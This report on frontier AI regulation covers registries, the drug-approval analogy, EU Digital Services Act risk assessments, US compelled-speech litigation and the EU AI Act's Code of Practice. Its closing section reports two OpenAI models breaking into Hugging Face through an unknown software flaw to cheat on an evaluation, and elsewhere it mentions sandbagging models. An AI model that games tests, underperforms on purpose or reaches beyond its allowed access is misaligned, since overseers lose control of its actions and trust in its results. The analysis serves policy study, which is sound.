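Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) proposed a more limited first step in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*. Developers of models slightly more capable than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, would describe them to the government in confidence without handing over the models. Offering or using an unregistered model would be illegal, so customers would have a reason to ask for proof of registration.

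McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) proposed a more detailed version in *AI Model Registries*. Developers would register a model before release and confirm or correct the entry twice a year. To reduce paperwork, they could group related models and keep full records only for the most capable. McKernon and colleagues left out licences and mandatory safety standards because they considered AI safety tests too immature to support them.

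| Proposal | What the government would learn | When | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues | How developers build, test and use frontier models | During development and after release | Reporting, with licences for the highest risks |
| Hadfield and colleagues | Size, training methods, training data and known capabilities | Before release or use | No one may use an unregistered model |
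| McKernon and colleagues | Also computation, architecture, hardware, security, test results and monitoring | Before release, then twice a year | Fines based on turnover, and customers must check registration |

A government could use these registers to find out whom to contact after an accident and which models a new rule would affect. They would not stop a developer from registering a dangerous model and releasing it the same day. If Congress guaranteed confidentiality and later decided to publish the safety results, developers could also demand compensation under *Monsanto*. A registry law should therefore specify from the start which entries the government may later publish.

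Some registration and reporting requirements for AI have become law. China announced a register of algorithms in 2021. McKernon and colleagues report that providers must submit their name, the field of use and a self-assessment within ten days of launch, and that the register's main purpose is to manage effects on public opinion. Later Chinese rules require a security assessment for some generative AI services offered to the public. In the United States, a 2023 executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, including their security measures and test results, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A federal developer register and licensing remain proposals in Congress. The EU requires developers to notify the Commission of models above a compute threshold, but does not require a licence before release.

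### Does the medicines model fit AI?

Carpenter and Ezell are sceptical about copying the FDA's approval process for frontier AI, at least for now. Drug approval depends on a clearly defined product. A molecule stays the same from the trial to the pharmacy, so results from thousands of patients are all evidence about the same drug. AI models keep changing after release, and the company that changes a model may not be the one that tested it.

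Drug regulators also know most of what can go wrong. Researchers have studied liver damage for decades, for example, and can measure how often a drug causes it. Some of the worst outcomes from AI have never happened, and testers can only look for dangers they have imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that American authorities ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

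The FDA sometimes accepts indirect measures of a drug's benefit, such as whether a tumour shrinks rather than whether the patient lives longer. Tests of dangerous AI abilities are also indirect, because they measure scores rather than deaths. Medical researchers can follow patients for years to check whether tumour shrinkage predicts survival, but nobody can run an equivalent study to check whether AI test scores predict a catastrophe.

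Enforcement is another difficulty. A failed drug poses little danger while it sits in a laboratory, but someone who steals an unreleased AI model can use it at once. Regulators also need to know what companies are doing. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and nothing comparable exists for AI. Even the FDA struggles after approval. For drugs it approved in 2008, companies made 85 commitments to do further studies, and five years later they had fulfilled only 26.

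It helps that frontier AI has few leading developers, and that training a large model takes so much computing power that data centre owners or regulators might notice an undeclared project. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think the obstacles may become solvable. They suggest learning from lighter rules first, as American regulators did between 1906 and 1962.

Congress passed the 1938 and 1962 laws after disasters, so that history is less reassuring than it sounds. Those disasters harmed people who took a particular drug, or their children, and the harm stopped when sales stopped. A pandemic started with an AI model's help would keep spreading after the developer withdrew the model. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that catastrophic risks may call for strict rules sooner.

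*Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes an approval scheme for frontier AI, recommends that governments take preparatory steps before imposing one. A regulator could begin with trial reviews that have no legal effect and see whether separate teams reach the same decision about the same model. If they do not, a binding decision to block the model would be arbitrary.

### Delay and new competitors

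Free-market critics reject approval in principle. R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* warned of an "onslaught" of AI regulation as the idea of approval spread. Waiting for approval leaves people without a useful product, and it can reduce safety if the new model is better protected than the one it would replace.

A review of an AI model need not take as long as a drug approval. Carpenter and Ezell observe that most of the cost of drug regulation comes from the required experiments, not from the agency's decision. Many AI tests take days or weeks, and developers already run them. The main exceptions are studies with human volunteers, such as those that test whether a model helps novices with laboratory work. A legal deadline would limit the delay, but under the 1938 approach an overworked regulator that missed the deadline would approve the model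 by default. A safer rule would let the regulator extend the deadline once, with published reasons.

Approval also favours large companies. If the tests and paperwork cost $10 million, they would add 1% to the cost of a $1 billion training run but 20% to the cost of a $50 million one. Suspicion is reasonable when staff of leading developers help to propose licences, as they did in *Frontier AI Regulation*. But in that paper Anderljung and colleagues also recommended subsidies for smaller organisations, and a high compute threshold would exempt most of them.

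Chemical law reduces the burden on companies by making them share data, so those selling the same chemical can rely on one toxicity study. Data sharing would help AI developers less, because even similar models need separate tests. Developers could still share test questions and methods, which would save a newcomer some of the work.

Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval works best in an industry with few companies, because a regulator can watch them all. If approval keeps newcomers out, it becomes easier to enforce, but customers have less choice. If cheaper training lets many more companies build dangerous models, the regulator will have more models to review and will find it harder to know who is building them.

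### Open-weight models

Approval would affect open-weight models more than any others, because the developer publishes the weights and anyone can download, run and alter the model. The FDA can get a drug taken off the market if it discovers a new side effect. Similarly, a regulator that discovers a new danger in a model that runs only on the developer's computers can order the developer to change the filters or shut the model down. Neither step works on an open-weight model once thousands of people have their own copies.

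The regulator would therefore have to decide, once and for all, whether the model is safe in the hands of anyone who might alter it. It could not rely much on safeguards that users can remove. For a model containing dangerous knowledge, this might effectively ban open release, even if the regulator would approve the same model as a hosted service.

Supporters of open models can reasonably object that the ban would hurt researchers, small companies and people who do not want to depend on a few suppliers, though it would apply only to models that are dangerous once their safeguards are removed. A regulator could test for this by retraining a copy of the model to remove its refusals and then measuring what it can do. A less capable model would pass, and its developer could publish it.

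A regulator could also borrow the idea of phases. A developer would first offer the model as a hosted service and could publish the weights later if no serious problem appeared. This would reveal some unexpected uses while the developer could still respond. It would reveal less about what people could do after removing the safeguards, so the regulator would still need the retraining test.

Models from abroad are harder to control. REACH makes the importer register a foreign chemical unless the foreign manufacturer appoints a representative in the EU. Someone who downloads a model from a foreign website is arguably its importer. The ban on using unregistered models that Hadfield and colleagues propose would cover individuals as well as companies, but the government could hardly check every private computer. It could more easily require cloud companies and large model-sharing websites to refuse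 unregistered models.

Carpenter and Ezell conclude that international agreement would matter far more for AI than for medicines, because the harm from a model could spread across borders. A country acting alone could stop its own developers from publishing a dangerous model, but it could not stop its residents from obtaining a similar one released elsewhere.

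## Online platforms: one duty enforced in Europe and blocked in California

Harm from online platforms is harder to count than harm from an oil fire or a bad drug because it is spread across hundreds of millions of users. Some of it also comes from legal speech. The European Union has required the largest platforms to assess the risks of their own services since 2023, and in 2026 it began fining companies whose assessments were poor. California enacted a similar duty in 2022 to protect children, but a federal appeals court held that it probably violated the right to free speech. AI developers could raise the same objection to an American law that requires them to write down how dangerous their models are.

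### The yearly cycle under the Digital Services Act

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires risk assessments from very large online platforms and search engines, those with more than 45 million users in the EU. The European Commission designates these services, and its *List of designated VLOPs and VLOSEs* contained 28 of them in November 2026, including TikTok, Amazon and Wikipedia. The Commission added ChatGPT to the list on 31 August as a search engine with 159 million monthly users. The duties begin four months after designation, so OpenAI's first assessment is due around the end of 2026.

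A threshold based on user numbers is a reasonable measure of exposure, but a service crosses it only after it becomes popular. A model that its developer uses only internally would never cross it.

Each designated company goes through the same steps.

1. It assesses the severity and probability of harm from the design and use of its service. It does this at least once a year, and also before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks.
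2. It adopts reasonable, proportionate and effective safeguards.
3. It sends the assessment to the Commission.
4. It hires an outside auditor, who must have no conflicts of interest, to check its compliance every year.
5. It publishes the assessment and the audit, leaving out confidential information.

The company's assessment must cover illegal content, fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health, wellbeing and the safety of minors, a list that *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* calls broad and ambiguous. The act contains no acceptance criterion for any of these, so the company decides which risks are low. The company also doesn't need the Commission's consent to launch a feature, even one it had to assess first.

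Publication is slow. The Commission designated the first services in April 2023, so their first assessments were due that August, but the public first saw them 15 months later, in late November 2024. *Reading the Systemic Risk Assessments for Major Speech Platforms* (Bernard, 2024) reviewed five of them that December. The same delay would matter more for AI models, which change faster than social networks.

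### What reviewers found in the assessments

Companies organise their assessments differently, which makes them hard to compare. Bernard found that Meta sorted the act's list of risks into seven categories of its own and added an eighth for deceptive and misleading content. The Knight Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) called for consistent and reliable metrics.

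Scott and Jahangir (2026) note in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that TikTok's 2026 report counted 75.7 million videos labelled as AI-generated in a year, but that it was unclear how many such videos the platform carried. TikTok would have labelled about three quarters of them if there were 100 million, but fewer than 8% if there were a billion.

The Commission and national regulators took a more favorable view in their first report on these risks. They found "massive risks" but judged the platforms' management of them generally effective, according to Agence Europe's *Commission identifies “massive risks” on online platforms*. They relied on data from the platforms, so their conclusion is only as reliable as the companies' reporting. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), a critique of the report, argues that regulators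 need to examine the assessments critically and draw on research by academics and civil society groups.

The yearly cycle seems to make companies update the risks they look for. In 2026 Google added the risk that people use AI when thinking about suicide, and Snapchat added the recruitment of children into crime. Most companies also compared their child protection with guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, which they had not done the year before. This is modest evidence that a regulator can improve assessments by publishing guidelines. But Scott and Jahangir caution that the documents measure companies against the act's list of risks and do not establish whether users are safe.

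Outside auditors can be tough on the companies that hire them, but their findings change little unless a regulator acts on them. FTI Consulting, which Pornhub hired, rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. It also rejected Pornhub's reasons for refusing site-wide age checks, but Pornhub refused again to introduce them.

### Fines for a poor assessment

Temu, a Chinese-owned online marketplace, was the first company fined for an inadequate risk assessment under the Digital Services Act. The European Commission opened its case in October 2024, issued preliminary findings (formal accusations that the company may answer) in July 2025, and fined Temu €200 million in May 2026. The Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists three faults in Temu's 2024 assessment.

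- Temu used general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own site.
- It seriously underestimated how often customers would meet illegal products.
- It did not properly assess how its recommendations and its payments to influencers could spread them.

The second fault is the hardest to prove, because the regulator needs its own estimate of the risk. An independent testing organisation bought products from Temu on the Commission's behalf. A very high percentage of the chargers it selected failed basic safety tests, and many baby toys contained excessive chemicals or parts that could choke a child. Customs records supported these findings. Jahangir (2026) reported in *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* that Temu disagreed with the decision.

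Temu then had to submit a plan for what officials called a "state-of-the-art risk assessment" (Cyprus Mail's *EU fines Temu €200 million over unsafe products*, 2026). The Commission accepted the plan on 26 October 2026, two years after opening the case. Three weeks later it issued new preliminary findings against Temu, this time over weak safeguards, including ineffective product checks and penalties for sellers (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*).

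Other cases have followed the same pattern.

| Company | What the Commission faulted in the assessment | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Temu | Generic evidence, and illegal products underestimated | €200 million fine in May, plan accepted in October |
| AliExpress | Spread of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit goods | €550 million fine in July |
| TikTok | Feeds that keep showing users similar harmful videos | Preliminary findings in November |
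| Meta | Scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram | Preliminary findings in December |

The European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) covers both AliExpress's risk assessment and its safeguards. One flaw was that AliExpress had not realistically assessed whether it had enough staff to review suspicious products, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU fines AliExpress €550 million over DSA breaches* (2026). AliExpress said it would appeal, DW reported. The TikTok case concerns the design of the feed itself. Isola (2026) points out in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that this has implications for other platforms with similar feeds.

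Meta had identified scam advertising as a risk, but the risk stayed largely unchanged through its first four annual reports. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission also faults Meta for not sufficiently assessing tactics scammers use repeatedly, such as AI-generated videos of public figures praising an investment. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

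An AI regulator could apply the same standards. It could reject an assessment that cites general research on biological weapons but contains no tests of the model itself, or one that ignores how new tools make the model more dangerous. Showing that a developer underestimated a risk would be harder than it was with chargers, which the Commission could buy and check for faults, because the regulator could count a model's dangerous answers but not the attacks that might follow from them.

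### The assessment that X did not make

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could ask its chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real people. Some used it to undress children in photos. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at at least 23,000.

On 26 January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its platform. The Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) also raises the narrower issue of whether X sent the Commission a special assessment before launching those functions. By 6 November the Commission had listed no further step on Grok.

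Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports had assessed Grok. X may argue that it did not have to, because the Commission has designated X but not Grok. The duty extends to a platform's "related systems", but CREATe explains that the act does not define the term. Vergnolle concluded from the corporate and technical links between the two that Grok is either part of X or related to it. That argument by X would let any platform leave its most dangerous feature out of the assessment by treating it as a separate service. In its 2026 report, X acknowledged that AI makes sexual images of real people cheaper to produce, but Scott and Jahangir found that it mostly treated these images as made elsewhere.

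The rule on assessing new features before launch has a related weakness, which is that a company files nothing if it decides a feature isn't critical, so the regulator may learn of any danger from the news. An AI law could close part of this gap by requiring developers to notify the regulator of every major new feature and briefly explain any decision not to assess one.

Enforcement has also become a diplomatic matter. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly because its blue checkmarks misled users. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department applied in September 2026 to support X's attempt to have that case annulled. The fine did not concern a risk assessment, but the Commission must expect similar opposition if it acts on Grok.

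### California's version

The California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022 covered businesses with online services that children under 18 were likely to use. Before launching a new service or feature, a company had to write a "data protection impact assessment". The assessment had to address, among other things, whether the design could expose children to harmful or potentially harmful content. The company then had to make a timed plan to reduce the risks before children gained access, and review the assessment every two years.

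The state attorney general could demand a copy, due within five business days, but had to keep it confidential. Penalties were up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent breach and $7,500 for an intentional one, so a negligent breach affecting 100,000 children could cost $250 million.

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, sued the attorney general, Rob Bonta. A federal district judge blocked the whole act in September 2023. California appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states.

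### Why the Ninth Circuit objected

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. How strictly a court examines a law that compels speech depends on what people must say. Under the ruling in *Zauderer* (1985), a state can fairly easily require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells. Most other laws that compel speech must pass strict scrutiny, a test that few laws pass. The law must serve a compelling interest and restrict speech no more than necessary.

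In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (August 2024), the Ninth Circuit reached its conclusion in four steps.

1. Writing a report for the government is speech, even if the public never reads it.
2. The act required more than facts. A company had to give its opinion on whether content might harm children, and then plan to reduce their exposure to it. The court thought this made companies censors on the state's behalf.
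3. These opinions were not ordinary commercial speech, because they went well beyond the terms on which a company offers its service. Strict scrutiny therefore applied.
4. Protecting children is a compelling interest, but California had less restrictive options. It could have encouraged voluntary content filters, educated parents and children, or enforced existing criminal laws.

The case was at an early stage, so the court decided only that NetChoice was likely to win on this point. It kept the block on the assessments and the provisions that made no sense without them. It lifted the block on the rest of the act and sent those provisions back to the district judge for closer study.

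The court also suggested that a state might be free to make companies measure and report some risks from their services, which matters for AI. It objected to this requirement because the risk was children seeing speech that the state disliked.

### Later rulings

In September 2024 the Ninth Circuit ruled in *X Corp. v. Bonta* on another California law, which required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The court held that this requirement too probably violated the First Amendment, because it forced companies to take positions on controversial subjects. California agreed in a 2025 settlement not to enforce it.

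The district judge blocked the whole design code for a second time in March 2025. The judge reasoned that the code's coverage depended on a website's content, because a company had to consider whether its material would attract children. California appealed again.

Courts have been less hostile to disclosures that do not concern content. In August 2025 a federal judge refused to block two California climate laws, one requiring large companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions and the other requiring them to report the financial risks they face from climate change. That November the Ninth Circuit suspended the climate-risk law, but not the emissions law, while it considered an appeal. Its short order gave no reasons, but the distinction may reflect the fact that emissions are measured while climate risk is partly a forecast. In March 2026 a judge also refused to suspend California's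 law on AI training data, despite xAI's compelled-speech claim.

### Would the same reasoning block AI risk assessments?

Courts do not have to treat a duty to assess catastrophic AI risk like a duty to assess harmful content. How similar the two duties are varies by danger, and depends mostly on whether the harm is caused through speech and whether a developer can report facts about it.

| Danger | Does the harm pass through speech? | What could a developer report as fact? |
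|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Mostly, since the model explains something to a person | Test scores, though their link to real attacks is disputed |
| Cyberattacks | Partly, since the model may write code or carry out the attack itself | How many test systems the model broke into |
| Loss of control | Hardly, since the model acts against its instructions | Past incidents and behaviour in tests, but not the chance of a disaster |

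A developer challenging such a law would first argue that a chatbot produces text, and that some of the biology that worries governments is already in journals and textbooks. A duty to assess whether the model might give "dangerous information", and then to prevent it, resembles the Californian duty to assess harmful content and plan to reduce it. The developer would add that the likelihood of an AI catastrophe is a matter of opinion on which experts differ widely. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit blocked California from requiring cancer warnings for glyphosate, a weedkiller, largely because most regulators did not share the view behind the warning. A required declaration that a company's product might cause mass deaths would be far more damaging to the company than a cancer warning.

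The state would reply that safety law has always made companies write down such judgements. Drug makers report side effects, chemical companies classify hazards, and reactor operators estimate how often accidents will happen. If every judgement in these documents triggered strict scrutiny, much of this regulation would be at risk of being struck down. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court said it was not questioning the legality of long-accepted health and safety warnings. The state would also argue that it wants to prevent deaths and damage, not to influence which ideas people encounter.

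The state has the better argument when the law requires test results, descriptions of safeguards and incident reports. An AI agent that breaks into a hospital's computers does harm without persuading anyone, and counting how often it succeeds in a test is much like measuring how often a brake fails. The developer's argument is stronger against a duty to estimate the probability of human extinction, because no measurement settles the answer. Biological risk falls between the two, since a court might accept a report on how much a model helps novices in a laboratory but object to a broad duty to suppress information about pathogens.

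An AI law could survive strict scrutiny. Preventing a pandemic is plainly a compelling interest, and the alternatives that counted against California, such as content filters for parents, look weak here because they would not protect anyone from a virus released by a stranger. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving terrorist groups even some kinds of training and advice. But the state would have to show that written assessments reduce the danger, and the evidence for that is thin even in older industries.

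### Drafting choices that lower the risk

A legislature can avoid much of the problem through the wording of the duty.

| More open to challenge | Easier to defend |
|---|---|
| "Assess whether the model may produce harmful content" | "Report how often the model completes these hacking tasks" |
| "State whether the model threatens humanity" | "List the tests performed, their results and their known limits" |
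| "Explain how you define and handle misinformation" | "Describe any safeguards against the theft of model weights" |
| "Plan to remove information that could be misused" | "Report incidents that caused death, injury or a security breach" |

It also helps to define the covered harms by their physical results, such as deaths or damage to infrastructure. A law that lets a company describe its own safety policy, if it has one, compels less speech than one that imposes the state's categories. Putting the duty to assess in a separate section would help the other duties survive if a court struck it down, since the California ruling also blocked provisions tied to the assessments.

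Confidential filing protects trade secrets and spares a company from publicly condemning its own product, but the Ninth Circuit did not accept that it removes the First Amendment problem. Government testing would be safer from a First Amendment challenge, because a developer that has to give inspectors access to a model does not have to express a view, and the government can write its own conclusions.

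A law limited to facts would give a regulator test scores but not the argument that a safety case builds on them. It would also make the Commission's approach to Temu harder to copy. An American regulator could punish a developer for falsifying a test result, but if it fined the developer for honestly underestimating risk, the developer could object that the state was punishing an opinion. A legislature could reduce this problem by penalizing a failed test or a missing safeguard, while leaving the developer free to disagree in writing about what the result means.

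## The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers of models already on the EU market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. As under the Digital Services Act, companies assess the risks themselves, send the results to the Commission and need no permission to launch. AI developers can also follow a voluntary code of practice that explains each step of the assessment.

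### Which models the duties cover

The duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that comes specifically from the abilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread through the many products built on them.

The European Commission's *Article 51* puts a model in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations in total. The Commission can also add a model by deciding that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, who must be independent of AI developers.

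Heron is a hypothetical model whose developer plans to train it for 60 days on 20,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second. That comes to about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, four times the threshold, which Heron will cross on day 15.

The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, points out that the Act's recitals expect developers to know in advance, because training such a model takes a lot of planning. Heron's developer should therefore notify the Commission soon after it settles on the training plan, rather than wait until day 15.

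It may also argue that Heron does not pose systemic risk. This argument must be based on the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission publishes a list of models classified as posing systemic risk.

This right to object will matter more as computing gets cheaper. If renting one of Heron's chips costs $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million, far less than the leading developers spend. The threshold captured every frontier model in July 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), but it will also capture more and more models well behind the frontier. The Commission can raise the threshold, and must when necessary to keep up with the technology, but it was still 10²⁵ in the July 2026 version of the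 Act.

### Four duties, and what is binding

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, an online copy of the central provision, lists four duties for developers of these models:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including tests in which people try to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, release or use
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
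- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack

The Act does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is acceptable. Much of that detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote over nine months. The Code turns the four duties into ten commitments. One is to write a safety framework, which contains the developer's own criteria for acceptable risk.

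| Document | Who writes it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | EU lawmakers | Binding, with fines |
| Code of Practice | Experts appointed by the Commission | Voluntary, and one way to show compliance with the Act |
| Safety framework | The developer | A commitment under the Code |

Samwald and colleagues state that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" that a developer complies with the Act. The Commission also cannot fine a developer simply for departing from the Code. It must show a breach of the Act, though it must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets the fine. A developer that refuses to sign has the same four duties and must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them. Once the EU publishes an official technical standard, developers that follow it will have stronger protection than the Code gives, because they will be presumed to comply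 with the duties the standard covers.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list of signatories in August 2025.

### Identifying the risks

A signatory must complete a full assessment at least before it releases a model. It begins by listing the risks the model could pose. Four are always on the list:

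1. **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.** The model could make attacks or accidents easier or more destructive.
2. **Loss of control.** People could lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down the model.
3. **Cyber offence.** The model could enable sophisticated attacks on a large scale, for example on power grids.
4. **Harmful manipulation.** The model could distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers.

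The developer must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to public mental health or to democratic processes. For each risk, it writes scenarios describing how the harm could happen. One scenario for Heron might be that a criminal gang with little technical skill uses the model to break into hospital computers and demand a ransom.

The Code names four risks that developers must assess, which prevents them from leaving out the most serious ones, as X left Grok out of its platform assessments. The search for further risks depends much more on the developer's imagination. The Code calls for a "structured process" but does not require an established method such as STPA, which engineers use to analyze hazards in aviation.

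### Analysing them

The developer next gathers evidence about each risk. Some of it does not depend on the model, such as records of past incidents or interviews with experts. The rest comes mainly from model evaluations, which must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour.

Testers must try to bring out everything the model can do. They have to match the skill of the people who might misuse it and give it the tools it would have in real use. They should also guard against a model that deliberately performs badly. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 working days appropriate for most risks and test methods.

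Suppose the testers remove Heron's safeguards and let it attack 40 test networks, and it breaks into 11 of them (27.5%). The developer uses this result and its scenarios to estimate the probability and severity of the harm. The Code allows the estimate to be given in words, such as "unlikely" combined with "high impact". This reflects how little anyone knows about these probabilities, but it also makes the estimate hard to prove wrong.

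Outside evaluators must also test the model. They must be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the developer, and they need the same kind of access as the developer's own staff, including to versions of the model with the fewest safeguards. The developer can do without them if the model is similar to one already judged safe, or if the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty.

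This requirement has support among specialists. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports that 62% to 87% of surveyed experts, depending on the risk, agreed that independent audits before release would be effective. But developers choose their own evaluators under the Code, the arrangement that made pollution auditors in Gujarat unreliable. The Code does require developers to explain their choice and pass on any available reports from the evaluators.

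### Setting tiers and deciding

The developer compares the results with its own acceptance criteria. For the four fixed risks, these must include measurable tiers based on what the model can do. At least one tier must lie above the model's current level, so that the developer has planned for the next step up. Heron's developer might write these tiers for cyber offence:

| Tier | Break-ins without safeguards | What the developer must do |
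|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 20% of test networks | Monitor use |
| 2 | 20% to 50% | Filter requests, check the identity of some users, protect the weights |
| 3 | Over 50% | Do not release |

Heron is in tier 2. The Code also requires a safety margin for errors and later improvements. The developer has chosen 10 percentage points, so it will treat Heron as tier 3 if the success rate could be above 40%.

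Eleven successes in 40 tests are consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 15% to 44%, so the true rate could fall within the margin. If the developer ran 200 tests and Heron succeeded in the same proportion, the range would narrow to about 21% to 34%, which is outside the margin. A developer who reads the Code honestly should run the extra tests, but the Code does not set the size of the margin or the number of tests.

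The developer then adds the tier 2 safeguards and repeats the assessment. Suppose outside evaluators find a way around the filters. The developer fixes the weakness, tests again and concludes that the risk is acceptable. Under the Code, the developer may proceed with developing, releasing or using the model only if it reaches that conclusion.

Developers thus decide for themselves how much risk to accept. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the requirement to set the tiers in advance an important restraint, because a developer can't simply relax them when it wants to launch. The developer can still revise its framework, which weakens the restraint, but it must record the reasons and send the new version to the AI Office within five working days. The AI Office would at least notice if the developer changed a tier just before a release.

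### Reporting and updating

The developer must send the AI Office a Model Report by the day of release. The report has to justify the decision to proceed and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also include all relevant test results and describe the safeguards and their limitations. This is close to a safety case, but the developer does not need the regulator to accept it before releasing the model. If the AI Office believes that the developer is acting in good faith, the developer may send an interim version by the deadline and the full report up to 15 working days later. The operator of a British oil platform, by contrast, has to submit its safety case six months before starting work.

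The report must also contain at least five random samples of the model's behaviour from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can judge whether the test worked properly. But if 5% of the test runs went wrong in a revealing way, five samples would include none of those runs 77% of the time. With sixty samples, that chance would fall below 5%. The AI Office can ask for more than five.

A developer normally updates the report on its most capable models every six months. It must also update the report when something, such as a near miss or a new tool, seriously weakens the original justification. Suppose Heron's developer later wants to let the model run programs unsupervised for hours. If this would materially change what Heron can do, the developer must finish a new assessment before offering the feature. This requirement avoids one of the mistakes Boeing made when it expanded MCAS.

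Serious incidents have their own deadlines, counted from the day the developer learns that its model was involved.

| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

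After release, developers must also give outside evaluators free access to continue testing, unless the model counts as similar to one already judged safe. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of a finding by more than 30 working days. These protections partly provide the "safe harbor" that American researchers have asked for.

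### Models similar to ones already judged safe

Full testing of every minor variant would waste effort, so the Code requires less testing for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" when compared with a reference model the developer knows well. The new model qualifies only if the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm and it scores no higher than the reference model on relevant quick tests, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. There must also be no other known difference between the two models that would materially raise the risk.

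A model that passes for a given risk needs no outside evaluators for that risk. If it passes for every risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates.

This route has two weaknesses. A model released before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's assessment, as long as nothing else suggests its risks are unacceptable. The text also appears to allow a chain of comparisons. A developer could judge a second model similar to the first and a third similar to the second, with a minor improvement each time. The AI Office could prevent this by insisting on a comparison with the last model that outside evaluators tested.

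### What the Commission can do

The Commission alone enforces these rules, through the AI Office. The Commission's four main powers are to demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and obtain access to it (Article 92), request corrective measures (Article 93), and impose fines (Article 101).

Article 93, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures*, allows the Commission to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can also request new safeguards if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. It may talk to the developer first and make any safeguards the developer offers in those talks legally binding.

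The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover for companies with a turnover above €500 million, and €15 million for smaller ones. A company with €20 billion in turnover could pay up to €600 million, while one with €50 million could in theory pay €15 million, or 30% of its turnover. As Stan notes, the Commission can fine a developer just for refusing an information request, so it can impose a fine without first proving that a model is dangerous.

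The unit that will evaluate models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is fewer than the 45 in the FAA office that oversaw Boeing's delegates. If developers release 15 models a year that need a full assessment, and three people spend 20 working days repeating the tests for each of the four fixed risks on each model, the work would take 3,600 person-days. That is a little under half of what 36 people can provide in a year. The unit could do this in principle, but the same people may also have to read the Model Reports, investigate incidents and design new tests.

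### The Hugging Face break-in

The first serious test of the rules came in July 2026, when two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face just before the Commission's powers took effect. Stan reports that the models, including OpenAI's flagship, Sol, reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. They did this to cheat on an evaluation.

OpenAI published its full report on 26 August. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, argues that the report avoided OpenAI's safety culture. It cites safety experts who found that staff noticed abnormal communications during testing in May but let training continue.

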